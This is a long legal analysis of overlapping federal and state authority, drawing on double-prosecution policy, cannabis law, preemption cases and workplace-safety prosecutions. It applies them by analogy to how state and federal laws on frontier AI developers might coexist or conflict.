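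No Assistant Attorney General had approved the federal prosecution. When the government noticed this on appeal, it asked to drop the case. The trial judge refused because the prosecutor had misled the court, and the Court of Appeals agreed by seven votes to six. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the policy mainly protects individuals from needless second prosecutions, so a defendant should benefit whenever the government asks a court to apply it. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting with Justice White, warned that federal prosecutors could convict someone as insurance against a state reversal, then drop the case once the state conviction was safe.

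Rinaldi won because the government supported him. The policy is "not constitutionally mandated", as the Court put it, and the current version expressly creates no enforceable rights. Every federal appeals court to consider the question has held that a defendant cannot use the policy to block a prosecution. In *WPP to State Attorneys re Petite Issues*, a West Virginia defence lawyer describes a client, R.N., who had pleaded guilty in a state court and was doing well on probation when federal officers arrested him. The federal prosecutor had not known about the state plea. The lawyer sent proof of it and asked for a dismissal, but the government said it would proceed.

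The department can also change the conditions without approval from a legislature or court. The version quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Snell* (1979) required prosecutors to demonstrate "compelling Federal interests". The present version requires a substantial federal interest and uses "compelling" only for the rare cases that proceed whatever the state result. The presumption in the defendant's favour partly offsets this change.

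Because the frontier AI statutes rely on civil penalties, another Justice Department policy is closer to what a developer would need. Since 2018, department lawyers settling with a company have had to consider, under the Justice Manual, what the company has already paid to other federal, state, local or foreign authorities for the same misconduct. Like the Petite policy, this one creates no enforceable rights, and it doesn't cover what a state should do when the federal government has collected first.

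Congress has written restraint into law for a few federal crimes, including theft from interstate shipments, wrecking trains and rioting. For these crimes, a state conviction or acquittal on the merits bars a federal prosecution for the same acts. A defendant can enforce that bar in court, and the Attorney General cannot waive it. Because these statutes refer to the acts a person committed, they avoid the reasoning in *Gamble*. A federal AI statute could apply the same rule to civil penalties, so that a state judgment against a developer for failing to report an incident would bar a federal penalty for the same failure. One federal AI bill has a related provision, a stay of state suits, which makes the state wait instead.

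### Cannabis, where the two laws disagree

The Petite policy deals with cases where both governments want to punish. They disagree about cannabis, which federal law prohibits and most states now license for at least some uses.

In 1970 Congress placed marijuana in Schedule I of the Controlled Substances Act, the strictest category, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use (Collins, 2026, *Federal Schedule III and State Cannabis Systems Legislative Brief Series*). But California voters legalised medical marijuana in 1996. In 2002 county deputies and federal drug agents came to the home of Diane Monson, who grew six plants there for back pain. The deputies concluded that California law allowed the plants, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents destroyed them.

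Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress had no power over marijuana that people grew at home or got free from friends, if it never left California. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Court rejected the argument six to three. Justice Stevens relied on a wartime case in which the Court had let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, because many such farmers together would affect the price. Home-grown marijuana could likewise enter the national market, and agents could not easily tell it from the rest. The school gun law and the violence law had stood alone and dealt with conduct that was not economic, but the drug law regulates a whole market. Justice O'Connor dissented, writing that she would not have voted for California's initiative but thought the Constitution left the state free to try it.

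Under *Raich*, Congress could probably regulate an AI model that a developer trains and uses only inside one state, even if the model never enters interstate commerce. Congress could reasonably conclude that a rule for commercial models would not work if equally capable in-state models were exempt.

The patients had asked whether federal agents could enforce the federal ban, and the Court held that they could. It did not strike down California's law. Congress had already partly answered the separate question of whether the federal ban displaces state legalisation. Section 903 of the Act, in Title 21 of the US Code, disclaims any intention to occupy the field and leaves state drug law in force unless there is a positive conflict with the federal Act, "so that the two cannot consistently stand together".

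Courts have disagreed about how much section 903 protects state cannabis laws. In 2008 a California appeals court rejected a challenge by counties that did not want to issue identity cards to medical marijuana patients. It read section 903 as ruling out obstacle preemption, so that state and federal law would conflict only if it was impossible to obey both. Two years later, in a case about an employee who had lost his job over medical marijuana, the Oregon Supreme Court held that the federal Act displaced the part of Oregon's law that affirmatively authorised the drug's use, because that authorisation was an obstacle to the federal ban. When Nebraska and Oklahoma asked the US Supreme Court in 2014 to strike down Colorado's licensing of recreational sales, the justices declined to hear the case.

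The anticommandeering rule also protects state legalisation, independently of section 903. Congress cannot require a state to keep marijuana illegal or to use its police against growers. If a federal court struck down Colorado's licensing system, Colorado could repeal its remaining marijuana penalties, leaving the federal government to police every grower itself.

### Memos, a budget clause and a new schedule

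After Colorado and Washington legalised recreational marijuana in 2012, the Justice Department told their governors in August 2013 that it would not sue the states for the time being. On the same day Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent federal prosecutors a memorandum listing eight federal priorities, such as keeping the drug from minors, preventing revenue from going to criminal gangs and stopping shipments to states where it was still illegal. Where a state had strong rules and enforced them, prosecutors were generally to leave other marijuana enforcement to the state. The memorandum stated that it gave nobody a legal defence.

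Cole's memorandum in effect set up a conditional division of labour. The Justice Department listed eight harms it wanted to prevent, and states had to control them to be left alone. Investors could use the list to judge whether a state was meeting these priorities before putting money into a licensed business, and many did.

On 4 January 2018, three days after California's first legal recreational sales, Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the Cole memorandum and four related ones. Federal prosecutors returned to using their ordinary discretion in deciding which cases to bring. Colorado's US attorney said that day that his office would not change its approach. The US attorney for Massachusetts said he could not promise immunity to any category of people in the state's legal trade. No wave of prosecutions followed, but for months a licensed shop's legal exposure depended heavily on its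 federal district.

Congress gave medical businesses firmer protection. Since December 2014, a clause in the Justice Department's annual budget has barred it from spending funds to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that people facing federal charges in California and Washington could stop the spending on their prosecutions if they had strictly complied with state medical law. The court also warned that their conduct was still a federal crime. Congress could restore the funding at any time, and prosecutors could then charge them for earlier conduct within the five-year statute of limitations. The clause has never covered recreational sales, and it lapses unless Congress renews it.

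Prosecutors' restraint also left other federal laws in force. Under section 280E of the tax code, a business that traffics in a Schedule I or II drug cannot deduct its ordinary expenses, so state-licensed shops have paid federal tax on money they spent on rent and wages. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear a Colorado dispensary's challenge to a tax investigation. Justice Thomas wrote separately, calling the federal position a "half-in, half-out regime" and questioning whether *Raich* still made sense.

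In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved federal policy partway towards that of the states. It announced that it was shifting state-licensed medical marijuana, and marijuana products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, to Schedule III, a much less restrictive category than Schedule I. All other marijuana, including everything sold for recreation, stays in Schedule I (Taft, *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*, 2026). According to Duane Morris' *Relief, Finally?*, state medical licensees can now register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) through a faster route that builds on state regulation. Their taxes may also fall, though the order itself does not settle anyone's tax liability.

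The acting Attorney General made this change by order, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a federal rule. Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026) describes three challenges to the order, now combined in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana and an association of drug-testing firms brought one. The attorneys general of Indiana, Nebraska and Louisiana brought another, but Louisiana has withdrawn. The challengers in the third include a company that says it spent more than eight years and $10 million seeking federal approval for its cannabinoid drugs, while competitors reached Schedule III with only state licences. The court has left the order in force while the case proceeds, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *DC Circuit keeps marijuana Schedule III order intact amid legal challenge*.

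A separate hearing began in June on whether to move all marijuana to Schedule III. In October the judge refused to reopen it for testimony on a critical report by the Government Accountability Office (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). The parties had filed their final briefs by early November, but the judge had not yet made a recommendation (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). Even if all marijuana moves to Schedule III, selling it outside the federal system for prescription drugs will remain a federal crime, so recreational shops will still depend on prosecutors leaving them alone.

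### When the stricter government is the state

The main difference between cannabis and AI is which government is more permissive. States that have legalized cannabis allow what federal law forbids, so a licensed shop benefits whenever federal officials do nothing. For frontier AI the state is stricter, so federal inaction does not relieve a developer of its state duties. The US attorney in San Francisco can decline a federal case but has no say over whether California's attorney general brings a state case.

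The cannabis and AI industries have asked Congress for opposite things. Cannabis businesses wanted Congress to withdraw from their field. In 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Gardner proposed exempting people who follow their state's marijuana law from most of the federal ban, which would have turned the Cole memorandum's approach into a statute, but the bill did not pass. AI companies that dislike state rules need Congress to legislate, because only a federal law can remove a valid state duty.

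State AI statutes also lack the protection that the anticommandeering rule gives to cannabis legalisation, because Congress can preempt a state's reporting duty. To keep such a duty, a state has to rely on Congress not acting, or on a savings clause if it does.

Section 903 would be a reasonable starting point for that clause. It gives up field preemption, and its test for conflict is hard to meet. A developer could nearly always obey two sets of rules about frameworks and reports by following the stricter one, so state process duties would usually survive. But the split between the California and Oregon courts shows that, under this wording, a judge could still find that a stricter state law obstructs federal policy. Congress could prevent that by adding that a state law does not conflict with federal law merely because it is stricter.

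Criminal law also offers a practical reason for federal restraint, but it applies weakly to AI. Federal prosecutors leave burglary to the states because there are too many burglaries for the small number of federal prosecutors to handle. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a modest federal office could watch all of them, and state officials would be watching the same companies. The two governments could not divide the work by volume, as they do with crime, and would have to divide it by subject or agree on which goes first.

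They could make such an agreement informally, and it might work for years. The cannabis industry grew large under that kind of understanding, partly because fully enforcing the federal ban would have been expensive and unpopular. A state relying on federal forbearance over its AI law would have less protection, because suing a state over one statute costs little and the present administration has already turned against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A developer relying on a state attorney general's forbearance would be no safer, since most states elect that official and a successor could bring cases over earlier conduct until the statute of limitations expired.

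## When federal law displaces state crimes: Pennsylvania v. Nelson and Kansas v. Garcia

Federal law can preempt state criminal law. The leading case is *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), in which the Supreme Court ended a twenty-year state sentence because Congress had passed its own law against the same conduct.

### Sedition in Pennsylvania

Steve Nelson was an acknowledged member of the Communist Party. A court in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, convicted him under the state's Sedition Act, sentenced him to twenty years in prison and ordered him to pay a $10,000 fine and $13,000 in prosecution costs. Federal prosecutors also won a conviction against him under the Smith Act, a 1940 statute that makes it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force.

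Nelson could have objected to being punished twice, as Terance Gamble later did, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court addressed the prior question of whether the state could still enforce its sedition law against him. It found no words in the trial record directed against the government of Pennsylvania. All the alleged sedition was against the United States, and the court held that the Smith Act had displaced the state statute for that conduct. The US Supreme Court affirmed over three dissents.

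Chief Justice Warren relied first on the extent of federal law. Besides the Smith Act, the Internal Security Act of 1950 required Communist organisations to register and file annual reports on their officers and funds, and treated each day of failure to register as a separate offence. The Communist Control Act of 1954 exposed knowing party members to the penalties of the 1950 Act. Warren read the three statutes together as a plan that left the states no room to add anything. It made no difference that Pennsylvania was pursuing the same goal. Quoting Justice Holmes, he wrote that once Congress has taken up a subject, "coincidence is as ineffective as opposition".

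His second reason was that the federal interest was dominant. Congress had described Communist subversion as part of a world conspiracy and had made the FBI and the CIA responsible for intelligence about it. Sedition was therefore "in no sense a local enforcement problem".

Warren's third reason was that state prosecutions could interfere with federal ones. In 1939 President Roosevelt had asked police across the country to hand any information about espionage, sabotage and subversion promptly to the FBI. A year later the Bureau's director complained that people in a few states were trying to set up agencies to sift such information before it reached the Bureau, which would delay it. Another defect of Pennsylvania's statute was that a private person could start a prosecution, perhaps out of spite. Forty-two states, along with Alaska and Hawaii, had similar laws. Some were carefully drafted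 and others vague, and some punished mere membership in groups even where the members had complied with the federal registration rules.

Warren did not decide whether the Constitution allowed two punishments for the same acts against the United States, but he said the Court would not assume, without a compelling indication, that Congress had meant to permit them. Three years later, *Bartkus* and *Abbate* settled the constitutional question in favour of prosecutors.

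After *Nelson*, Pennsylvania could still use its laws against sabotage and violence at any time, and states could enforce their sedition laws again if Congress stopped regulating sedition. Warren also accepted *Fox v. Ohio*, explaining that the federal crime there was counterfeiting and the state crime was defrauding the person who received the false money. Pennsylvania lost only its power to punish the same wrong, against the same victim, as the federal statute.

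### What section 3231 preserves

Justice Reed, dissenting with Justices Burton and Minton, thought the earlier cases on occupied fields were about regulatory schemes, such as federal rules for carriers and warehouses, which a parallel state system might upset. In his view, the sedition laws involved no such scheme because they only made certain acts criminal. Congress had known about the state laws when it passed the Smith Act, which was modelled on New York's, and had never declared federal law exclusive. The Justice Department had also told the Court that in fifteen years the state laws had not interfered with enforcement of the Smith Act. Reed seems to have had the stronger argument on this last point, since the officials who reported no interference were the ones whose work Warren wanted to protect.

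However, Reed's main distinction would not help a state defend an AI law, because a federal AI statute would probably require developers to publish frameworks and file reports, which is the kind of regulation he thought could exclude the states.

Reed also considered an argument from section 3231 of Title 18, the part of the US Code that contains most federal criminal law, decisive. The section's first sentence gives federal trial courts exclusive jurisdiction over federal crimes. The second provides that nothing in Title 18 shall "take away or impair" the jurisdiction of state courts under state law. Congress first enacted the provision in 1825, and Reed read a 1903 Supreme Court case as interpreting it to let states punish the same conduct unless Congress explicitly decides otherwise.

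The Supreme Court majority answered in a footnote that the second sentence merely limits the first. Without it, someone might argue that giving federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over federal crimes also took state crimes away from state courts. So section 3231 confirms that a state court can try a state crime even when a federal court could try the same conduct, but it does not settle whether the state crime is still valid.

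18 U.S.C. § 3231 would do little to protect a state AI law from preemption. Its second sentence says only that nothing in Title 18 takes away state courts' jurisdiction under state law, and Congress would probably put a statute about safety reports and civil penalties in another title. Its first sentence, which gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over federal crimes, could limit the states. If Congress created a federal AI crime and wanted state prosecutors to enforce it in state courts, it would have to make an exception to that rule.

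### Arizona's immigration crimes

In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down three parts of a 2010 Arizona law meant to drive out immigrants who were in the country unlawfully. Justice Kennedy cited *Nelson* for having treated an earlier decision on registering foreign nationals as a case of field preemption.

The first was the registration crime, which the Court held was field preempted. Kennedy added that the state crime would also have conflicted with federal law in practice. Arizona could have charged people whom federal officials had chosen not to prosecute, and its law ruled out probation, which federal law allowed.

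The second crime had no federal counterpart. Arizona made it a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $2,500 fine, for foreign nationals without work authorisation to seek or take a job. The federal Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 (IRCA) penalises employers who knowingly hire such workers, but it does not make working a crime. Congress had rejected proposals for criminal penalties on the workers. Kennedy therefore concluded that Congress had chosen not to make such work a crime and that Arizona's penalty was an obstacle to that choice, even though both governments wanted to deter illegal employment.

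This reasoning could matter for AI if Congress passed safety rules for frontier developers after considering and rejecting mandatory outside audits. A developer would then argue that a state audit requirement undid that choice, even if the federal statute never mentioned audits.

The third provision let police arrest someone without a warrant if they had probable cause to believe the person had committed a deportable offence. The justices struck it down because federal officials decide whether to deport someone, and that decision can affect relations with other countries. For the time being, the justices upheld a fourth provision, which required police to check the immigration status of people they had stopped and reasonably suspected of being in the country unlawfully. Congress had encouraged that kind of contact between state and federal officers.

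Much of the argument in *Arizona* concerned foreign relations. Kennedy wrote that foreign governments concerned about their citizens must be able to deal with "one national sovereign, not the 50 separate States", partly because mistreating foreigners in America could lead to mistreatment of Americans abroad.

### Social Security numbers in Kansas

The Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) also involved IRCA, but this time the state won. Ramiro Garcia, Donaldo Morales and Guadalupe Ochoa-Lara worked in restaurants without authorisation. Each had put another person's Social Security number on tax-withholding forms and on a federal I-9 form, which employers use to check that someone may work in the country. Morales admitted buying his number from someone he met in a park. The woman whose number Ochoa-Lara used told investigators that income she never earned had appeared under it.

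Kansas charged the three under its ordinary laws against identity theft and false documents, which apply to both citizens and foreigners. IRCA restricts the use of I-9 forms and any information "contained in" them to enforcing certain federal laws, so the state dropped the charges based on the I-9s and relied on the tax forms. The Kansas Supreme Court reversed the convictions anyway, because the same numbers also appeared on the I-9s.

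None of the nine Supreme Court justices accepted that reading. Justice Alito pointed out that it would cover true information as well as false. Under that reading, if an employee named Jim Smith put his name on an I-9 and later robbed a bank, prosecutors could not put his name in the indictment.

The justices split five to four on whether IRCA preempted the prosecutions by implication. Alito, writing for the majority, found no occupied field because tax forms are not part of the system for checking work authorisation. They help governments collect income tax, and a false number on one can corrupt wage records and the benefits that depend on them. He also found no conflict with a decision by Congress, because a fraudulent federal withholding form is a federal crime, whereas Arizona had punished something that Congress chose not to make a crime.

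The remaining argument was that state and federal criminal law overlapped. Alito wrote that overlap does "not even begin to make a case for conflict preemption". The states have had primary responsibility for criminal law since the country began, and he thought it would turn the federal system upside down if every new federal crime displaced its state equivalent. He added that state prosecution is entirely consistent with federal interests in most cases of overlap. Warren started from nearly the opposite position in *Nelson*, where the Court would not presume that Congress wanted two punishments.

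The workers also argued that state prosecutions could upset federal priorities, for example when federal agents wanted an unauthorised worker's help with a bigger case. Alito replied that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to "the Laws of the United States", not to "the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". The two governments did not really disagree in this case, since federal authorities had played a part in all three investigations and the federal government supported Kansas. But Alito's principle would also apply if they did. An analysis on SCOTUSblog concluded that the principle rejects or limits the part of *Arizona* that relied on federal enforcement priorities.

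*Garcia* also weakens the third reason in *Nelson*. Warren had inferred a risk of interference largely from requests a president and an FBI director had made to local police. After *Garcia*, such requests would not displace a state crime unless a statute supported them.

### The loophole that Breyer saw

Justice Breyer, joined in dissent by Justices Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan, thought Congress had occupied a narrow field, which he described as policing fraud committed to demonstrate federal work authorisation. He relied on IRCA's bar on state use of I-9s and of the verification system. Those limits would achieve little if a state could write its own copy of the I-9, make new employees fill it in at the same time, and prosecute anyone who lied on the copy. Breyer warned that the decision opened "a colossal loophole", because people who hide their status by giving a false number on an I-9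 have to put the same number on their tax forms.

Breyer accepted that Kansas could have prosecuted Morales for using a false number to pay less tax or hide a criminal record. But at Morales's trial the prosecution elicited testimony that employees needed proof of eligibility to work, and the judge found that Morales had convinced his employer that he was "a legal citizen". These facts make it hard to agree with the majority that the case had nothing to do with work authorisation. Alito answered that getting a job is a different benefit from proving that one may hold it. That is a narrow distinction for a restaurant worker who needed to do both on the same day. The majority also didn't directly address Breyer's example of a duplicate form.

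The majority is more persuasive about the harm. Ochoa-Lara had also used his false number to lease an apartment, and the number's owner would have had the same trouble with her records whoever was using it. If state identity theft laws did not apply when the thief used the identity to get a job, many victims would be unprotected. Under Breyer's approach, courts would have to judge the same statute valid or preempted depending on what the prosecutor set out to prove, though that is not unusual in preemption law.

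The dispute could easily recur with AI. Suppose a federal statute required frontier developers to report incidents to a federal office and barred states from using those reports. A state might then require its own report on the same incident and prosecute a company that told the same lie in both. Under Breyer's approach, the prosecution would probably fail if its real purpose was to punish lying to the federal office. Under Alito's, the state would have a good chance if its report served a separate purpose, such as warning hospitals or local utilities.

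A state would find it harder to prosecute a lie told only to the federal office. Both *Arizona* and *Garcia* recognise an earlier ruling that people may not use state law to sue over fraud on the Food and Drug Administration, because such suits could disrupt its approval of medical devices. A federal agency that reviewed AI models might get similar protection. A state could still prosecute a company for lying to its customers.

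### Two rulings from 2026

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court considered whether national security can displace state law without a statute. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up there, killing five people and wounding 17. The blast permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army blamed the main contractor, Fluor, for failing to supervise the man, and Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. A federal appeals court ruled that federal law barred any such claim arising from combat activities under military command.

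The justices reversed by six votes to three in April 2026. Justice Thomas relied on *Garcia* for the rule that preemption must come from the Constitution or a valid statute, and found that no provision of either barred the suit. The federal government's war powers did not bar it, he wrote, noting that during the Second World War the Court had let Pennsylvania apply its milk price rules to a contractor supplying soldiers on a military base. A contractor generally has a defence only when the government told it to do what the plaintiff complains about. In a 1988 case, for example, the Marines had specified a helicopter escape hatch that opened outward, and a dead pilot's father argued that state law required one that opened inward. Fluor, by contrast, had allegedly violated the Army's instructions.

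Alito, who had written *Garcia*, dissented with Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution itself gives power over foreign affairs and war exclusively to the federal government, so state laws that substantially interfere with that power are preempted even without a federal statute. In those fields he would not apply the presumption against preemption, and a milder conflict would be enough to displace state law. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, read the dissent as typical of three justices who favour broader preemption, placed Gorsuch close to Thomas on the narrower side, and was unsure about Barrett.

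Two months later, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the federal pesticide statute bars state claims over a missing cancer warning when federal regulators have approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). That statute has an express preemption clause, so the case did not alter the tests for implied preemption that *Nelson* and *Garcia* applied. *Hencely* had narrowed those tests by rejecting preemption based on a federal interest alone. Together the two rulings suggest that a developer's best protection from state law would be an express preemption clause in a federal statute.

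### Frontier AI as a national-security subject

A lawyer could use *Nelson* to argue for exclusive federal control of frontier AI. The most capable models may help people attack computer networks or develop weapons, and foreign governments have reason to steal them. On this view, a dangerous model threatens the whole nation, as sedition did, and the state where the developer has its offices has no special claim to regulate it. State rules might also complicate an agreement with another country about testing models, much as Arizona's arrests might have complicated diplomacy. If state officials had to review an incident report before federal investigators saw it, the review could cause the kind of delay that the FBI's director complained about in 1940.

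The opposing argument is that AI safety is ordinary public protection. If a model helped someone shut down a city's water supply, the harm would fall on that state's residents, and the state would have to deal with the emergency. Most customers use the models for everyday work rather than defence, and a duty to publish a safety framework resembles duties governments have long placed on other hazardous industries. Pennsylvania's prosecution of Nelson, by comparison, protected only the federal government, since nobody had found any evidence of sedition against the state.

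Without a comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI, the national-security argument for displacing state AI laws fails on Warren's first reason, which in *Nelson* rested on three acts of Congress aimed at the same subject. Federal export and espionage laws apply to AI companies, but they do not regulate how a developer manages a model's risks. The 2025 executive order against state AI laws cannot substitute for a statute, because under *Garcia* federal officials' preferences do not displace a valid state law.

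Federal officials' support would not necessarily save a state law either. In *Nelson*, the Justice Department backed Pennsylvania and lost.

Warren's second reason, a dominant federal interest, is the strongest one for displacing state AI rules, but *Hencely* makes it hard to use alone. If state negligence claims over security on a base in a war zone are not automatically barred, it would be odd if federal law barred a state legislature from regulating a private company's safety reports. The comparison is imperfect because South Carolina's negligence law applies to everyone, while the state AI statutes apply to only a few companies. A developer could also argue that a public reporting rule affects security across the country, whereas Hencely's case was about one contractor's mistakes. Three justices would probably be receptive to these arguments. The other six did not rule out every claim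 of a dominant federal interest, but they required a significant conflict with a federal decision.

On the third reason, three similar state statutes are much less complicated than the forty-four Warren faced. A state could address most of the concern about delay by requiring developers to report to it no earlier than they report to federal officials, and by keeping sensitive details out of public versions of the reports.

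State rules would be more vulnerable to preemption if Congress built a system for frontier AI with registration, reports and a federal agency to review models. Even without a preemption clause, a judge might compare it to the registration of foreign nationals and strike down state rules that copied it. National security concerns would make it easier to infer that Congress meant to exclude state rules. A savings clause would make that inference much harder, and would protect state rules better than any argument from *Garcia* about overlapping crimes.

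If a Defense Department contract required a model to perform a task that state law forbade, the developer could rely on the helicopter case, Boyle v. United Technologies. That defence would not cover the version the developer sold to the public, or carelessness the department had not ordered.

Even a court that fully followed *Nelson* would probably leave the states a substantial role. Pennsylvania lost its sedition case but could still enforce its laws against sabotage and violence. A state that lost its frontier AI statute on national-security grounds could presumably still prosecute someone who used a model to wreck a power station, or a company that defrauded customers about what the model could do.

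## Workplace deaths: state homicide charges alongside federal safety rules

Since 1970 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act) has governed safety in most private workplaces in the United States. The states still have their ordinary laws against homicide and assault. An employer whose workers die can therefore face both federal inspectors and state prosecutors over the same conditions, much as a frontier developer might one day face both a federal AI regulator and a county district attorney.

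The Labor Department sets workplace safety standards under the OSH Act, such as limits on airborne chemicals, and its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces them. Most penalties are civil. In the 1980s, a wilful breach of a standard that killed a worker carried at most six months in prison for a first offence, and a breach that only injured someone was not a federal crime. Some state prosecutors thought this far too lenient and charged employers under state criminal law. The employers argued that the OSH Act had displaced state law.

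### The wire plant in Elk Grove Village

Chicago Magnet Wire Corporation coated wire with chemical compounds at a plant in a Chicago suburb. Federal inspectors visited in 1984 and found two violations, for which OSHA's *Inspection Detail* lists an initial penalty of $450. State prosecutors charged the company and five of its officers and managers with aggravated battery, reckless conduct and conspiracy. The indictments alleged that the defendants had injured 42 employees by exposing them to poisonous substances in an overheated, badly ventilated plant without safety instructions, protective equipment or health monitoring.

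The managers relied on section 18 of the OSH Act, which lets a state regulate any workplace hazard that no federal standard covers. To regulate a hazard that a federal standard does cover, a state must submit a plan for federal approval. OSHA had set exposure limits for the chemicals in question, and Illinois had no approved plan. The managers argued that a battery charge amounted to workplace regulation, because the threat of prison makes employers run their plants differently. A trial judge and an appeals court agreed and threw out the charges.

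In 1989 the Illinois Supreme Court reinstated the charges. Section 18 concerns safety "standards", which the OSH Act defines as rules requiring particular conditions, practices or processes, and battery law requires none of these. Battery law may well change how employers behave, but it also punishes, and it applies to everyone. OSHA could also penalise most breaches without proving fault, whereas prosecutors had to prove that the managers recognised the risk and wilfully failed to act. The charges therefore set no new standard, but added a penalty for conduct that, if proved, would already have breached the employer's federal duty to keep the workplace free of recognised deadly hazards.

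The court then considered what Congress had intended. The federal criminal penalties were so slight that it would be "totally unreasonable" to think Congress meant them to be the only ones, since that would turn a worker safety law into a grant of immunity. Congress had worried that some states would protect workers too little, so the federal standards were a floor. The Act also has a savings clause that preserves workers' compensation and employers' liability under state law for injuries and deaths at work. By preserving that liability, Congress had accepted that large damages awards would make employers more careful, just as prosecutions do.

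The managers' best objection was that state prosecutions could let local juries decide how safe a workplace must be. OSHA sets its limits after research into what is feasible, but a jury could effectively demand more or leave employers unsure what the law required. The court replied that the state was unlikely to prosecute a company that met OSHA's standards. That was probably true, but it gave employers no legal protection if a prosecutor brought charges anyway.

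The Justice Department sided with the state on the legal question. It had told a congressional committee that Congress did not intend the Act's limited penalties to deprive workers of protection under general laws against murder, manslaughter and assault. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers urged the US Supreme Court to stop the case, but the Court declined in October 1989. The Los Angeles Times (1989) predicted that this would encourage prosecutors to bring similar cases.

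A judge still acquitted all five executives after a trial in 1991, calling them "careless housekeepers" but not criminals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Toxic Exposure Ruled Unintentional; Bosses Acquitted*. Prosecutors had not proved that the executives intentionally exposed workers to toxicity above federal standards. The federal limits had not prevented the state trial, but they became the standard for judging the executives' conduct.

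The case against Film Recovery Systems, another company in the same suburb, was also hard to prove. A worker there died of cyanide poisoning, and in 1985 a court convicted three executives of murder, apparently the first such verdict in the country over a death at work. An appeals court threw out the convictions five years later, as the Associated Press' *On-the-Job Murder Convictions Voided* (1990) reported, because the trial judge had inconsistently found both that the executives knew they would probably kill someone and that they had merely been reckless. The three later pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter.

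### Michigan, New York and Texas

Other states' highest courts soon agreed with Illinois. In *People v. Hegedus* (1989), Michigan prosecutors charged a supervisor with manslaughter after a worker died of carbon monoxide poisoning in a company van with a faulty exhaust. A lower court ruled that federal standards on workplace carbon monoxide displaced the charge. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that safety standards prescribe practices before anyone is hurt, while criminal law responds to conduct afterwards. It gave the example of a factory explosion that killed both workers and passers-by. Under the employer's argument, the state could charge manslaughter for the deaths of the passers-by but not for those of the workers.

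The New York Court of Appeals considered worse facts in *People v. Pymm* (1990). Pymm Thermometer Corporation made mercury thermometers in Brooklyn. OSHA inspected four times between 1981 and 1984, cited the company twice and asked to see every area where it used mercury. The owners never mentioned the basement, where workers crushed broken thermometers to recover the metal. OSHA learned of it in 1985 and measured mercury vapour at almost five times the permitted level. One basement worker had gone months without a respirator and suffered brain damage. A jury convicted the defendants of assault, reckless endangerment, conspiracy and falsifying business records. The trial judge set aside the verdict, ruling that the OSH Act preempted the prosecution, but the higher courts restored it.

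The strongest resistance came from Texas, where two workers had died when the walls of a trench collapsed on them. In 1988, an appeals court ordered the acquittal of the company, Sabine Consolidated, and its president, holding that Congress had taken over the whole field of workplace safety. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, reversed over one dissent in *Sabine Consolidated, Inc. v. State* (1991) and noted that every other state to decide the question had allowed such prosecutions.

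*Sabine* is a harder case than the others. Texas charged a failure to act, which is a crime only if some law imposes a duty to act, and prosecutors found that duty in the state's occupational safety statute. The appeals court therefore had some reason to see the prosecution as enforcing a state safety rule. The higher court answered that the Texas duty was similar to the general duty in the federal Act, and that an employer could comply with both.

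A state manslaughter charge against an AI executive might fail for the same reason if the only duty the executive had neglected came from a state AI statute that federal law had displaced. The charge would be safer if it rested on a duty that binds everyone, or on one found in federal law.

### Licences for hazardous-waste workers

Three years after Illinois won the right to try the wire company's managers, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992) that the same federal Act overrode two of the state's safety statutes. An association of waste companies had challenged the statutes, which required licences for people who handled hazardous waste. OSHA already required 40 hours of training and three days of supervised field experience for most of this work. Illinois required 40 hours of training in an approved programme, a written exam and, for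 crane operators, 4,000 hours of experience, or about 500 working days. A company could comply with both sets of rules by following the stricter one.

The justices held, five to four, that the OSH Act preempted the licensing laws to the extent that they set training standards for these workers. Justice O'Connor, writing on this point for herself and three others, concluded that Congress wanted employers to face "only one set of regulations, be it federal or state". If states could add rules freely, she reasoned, Congress would not have needed to preserve, in section 18, their power over hazards that have no federal standard. States could also ignore the section's conditions for approving a state plan, which protect interstate commerce. She therefore found Illinois's extra rules an obstacle to what Congress intended.

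Justice Kennedy cast the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought that striking down state rules because they were in tension with federal purposes gave judges too much freedom, and he saw no real conflict between two sets of rules that both protect workers. In his view, section 18 expressly displaced state standards. This reading also limited how much state law was displaced, because the section mentions only standards.

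Justice Souter dissented, joined by Justices Blackmun, Stevens and Thomas. He read section 18 as an offer that let a state replace the federal standards, with nothing in the text penalising a state that declined the offer and added its own rules. He would have let the Illinois laws stand wherever an employer could comply with both state and federal rules. On the text alone, Souter's argument seems stronger, and his reading would also have been more faithful to the presumption against preemption. But Kennedy made the practical objection that this reading would let each state choose between federal rules, state rules and both together, and that Congress was unlikely to have wanted such a "hodge-podge".

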